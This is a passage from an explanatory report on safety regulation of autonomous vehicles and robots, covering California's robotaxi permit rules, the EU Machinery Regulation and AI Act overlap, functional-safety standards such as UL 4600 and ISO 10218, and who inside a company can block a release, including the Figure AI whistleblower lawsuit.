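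Robotaxi companies also need permission from a second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission. The law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the new rules do not change that agency's requirements. Waymo needed approval from both agencies for its new areas and its new vehicle, the Ojai. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the company's updated passenger safety plan on 14 August 2026.

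### Restricting a fleet without shutting it down

An approval is easier to give if the regulator can later take back part of it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles could not do this when Cruise's cars were blocking streets in August 2023. It could only suspend or revoke the permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

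Under the new rules, the regulator can restrict the number of cars, the area, the types of road, the weather or the hours, or require a person in the vehicle. It can do so immediately if the operation poses an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before anyone can finish investigating. The November 2026 ban on Waymo's driverless freeway driving seems to be such a restriction, since it removed one type of road and left the city service running.

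A company can get a restriction lifted by submitting data on how it has dealt with the problem. The rules don't specify how much data is enough. After Waymo's repeated entries into closed lanes, the department should ask how many closures the updated cars have handled correctly, by day and by night, and not just for a description of the new software.

The department may also suspend the permit for vehicles whose driving system is under an open recall. Suspension could keep a dangerous fleet off the road, but it also gives companies a reason to hesitate before filing a voluntary recall. A targeted restriction seems better when a company has reported the defect itself.

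The new reporting rules should help regulators notice problems earlier. According to the Assembly paper, the department used to learn about stranded cars through social media and the news. Companies must now report how long a car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of their cars were stuck at once. They must also report hard braking, but only for test vehicles, so the department will not routinely receive this evidence of near misses from robotaxis in commercial service.

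### Machines in the European Union

The European Union regulates warehouse and delivery robots as machinery. In December 2026 the Machinery Directive of 2006 still applies, but the Machinery Regulation will replace it on 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly paper. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, notes that machinery placed on the market before that date must comply with the Directive. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, explains that the Regulation applies directly in every member state, without national legislation.

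Both laws require the manufacturer to carry out a risk assessment, which starts with identifying hazards. For most machines, the manufacturer also checks its own compliance. The new Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is debatable whether this phrase covers a person detector that engineers train once and then leave unchanged, even though such a detector can miss people just as easily.

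The EU's AI Act was going to impose further requirements on some of the same machines. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* describes how both laws could have applied at once. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removed most of this overlap. Only a few articles of the AI Act now apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

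The new machinery rules may therefore apply for up to 18 months without those detailed requirements for AI. AI-driven machines would still be regulated during that time. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) says that manufacturers must assess risks based on current technical standards even before harmonised standards exist, and that they must also consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

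Software updates can require a machine to be reassessed, but often will not. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202* defines a "substantial modification" to include digital changes made after a machine has gone on sale. Under the final Regulation, a change counts only if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to need new protective measures. A retrained network that the manufacturer had always intended to install might therefore not count, so the original risk assessment has to cover planned updates.

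| | Must the company analyse hazards? | Who checks? | Does a software update reopen the approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal certification | Not for automated driving in general | The manufacturer; NHTSA can investigate later | No |
| California deployment permit | It needs a safety case that covers risk management, but the hazard list appears optional | The DMV, with outside experts if it chooses | Only if it brings one of the seven listed changes |
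| EU Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | Yes | Usually the manufacturer; an outside body for some machine-learning safety components | Only if it is unplanned and adds a danger that needs new protection |

### Four standards for autonomous machines

Standards contain more engineering detail than these laws. They are voluntary unless a law, a contract or an insurer requires them, but a company that ignores them may find it hard to defend itself after an accident.

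UL 4600 is the closest thing to a standard for safety cases. It covers autonomous products, especially driverless vehicles, and has been available since 2020. Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical AI Takes Functional Safety Cues From Automotive* singles out its emphasis on assessing hazards for the whole system. Developers have to identify hazards, argue that they have dealt with them, and have an independent assessor examine the case. The assessor can work for the same company if the role is sufficiently independent. When the software changes, the developer has to identify the affected parts of the safety case and update them. UL 4600 does not set a pass mark, such as a maximum number of deaths per mile, so two companies could comply with it and present very different levels of risk.

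**ISO 10218:2025** is the current edition of the main standard for industrial robots. One part is for the robot's manufacturer and the other is for the *integrator*, the company that installs the robot at a particular workplace. The division makes sense because the manufacturer cannot know who will stand beside the robot. Each must do a risk assessment, normally without a compulsory outside check, and should revisit it when an update affects a safety function. The standard is for industrial robots, so it is of little direct use to the company with the hospital robots.

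**ISO/IEC TS 22440** deals with AI in safety functions, such as a network that decides when a machine must stop. Andrew Johnston of the chip designer Imagination Technologies told Semiconductor Engineering that some existing standards explicitly exclude AI from functions that need very high reliability. The new specification is meant to set out when and how engineers may use AI. ISO and IEC were still drafting its three parts in 2025. The specification builds on IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. Under that standard, engineers begin with a hazard analysis, assessors with some independence check the work, and every modification needs an impact analysis.

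ISO 25785-1, the planned standard for humanoids, covers industrial robots that must balance actively to stay upright. It was still a draft in 2025. Until it is finished, makers of humanoids have to adapt standards written for machines that don't fall when they lose power, so their own hazard analysis matters more.

Industry may not wait for these documents. Adam White, a division president at the chip maker Infineon, told Semiconductor Engineering that robot makers in Asia are "not waiting for functional safety" before they build and demonstrate their machines.

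### Who can refuse a release

A safety case is of little use if nobody can stop a deployment when the case is weak. California's DMV can refuse a permit application when it finds an unreasonable risk, and the company can then ask for a hearing. But most decisions about new versions, sites and customers never reach a regulator, so they depend on who inside the company has the authority to refuse.

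A lawsuit against Figure AI, an American maker of humanoid robots, concerns this kind of disagreement. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure dismissed his concerns and his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly, and fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. According to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Gruendel also says he warned the chief executive that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. He says the company "gutted" a safety plan after he had presented it to prospective investors.

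Figure says that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations are falsehoods it will discredit in court. No judgment appears to have been reported, so the case is not evidence that Figure's robots are dangerous or that the company punished anyone for saying so.

Whatever the court decides, a company can prevent some disputes of this kind by settling beforehand what its head of safety may do. One reasonable arrangement lets the head of safety block a release and allows only the chief executive to overrule that decision, in writing, with a copy to the board. Safety engineers can be wrong or too cautious, so somebody needs the power to overrule them. But an executive who has to sign a statement that a known hazard is acceptable will probably read the safety case more carefully.

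Customers can also refuse deployment. The hospital owns the paths the ten robots would drive on, so it can ask to see the safety case, send its own staff to the braking trials, and write the conditions for withdrawal into the contract. Pedestrians on a public pavement have no contract and depend on the company and the regulator to refuse on their behalf.
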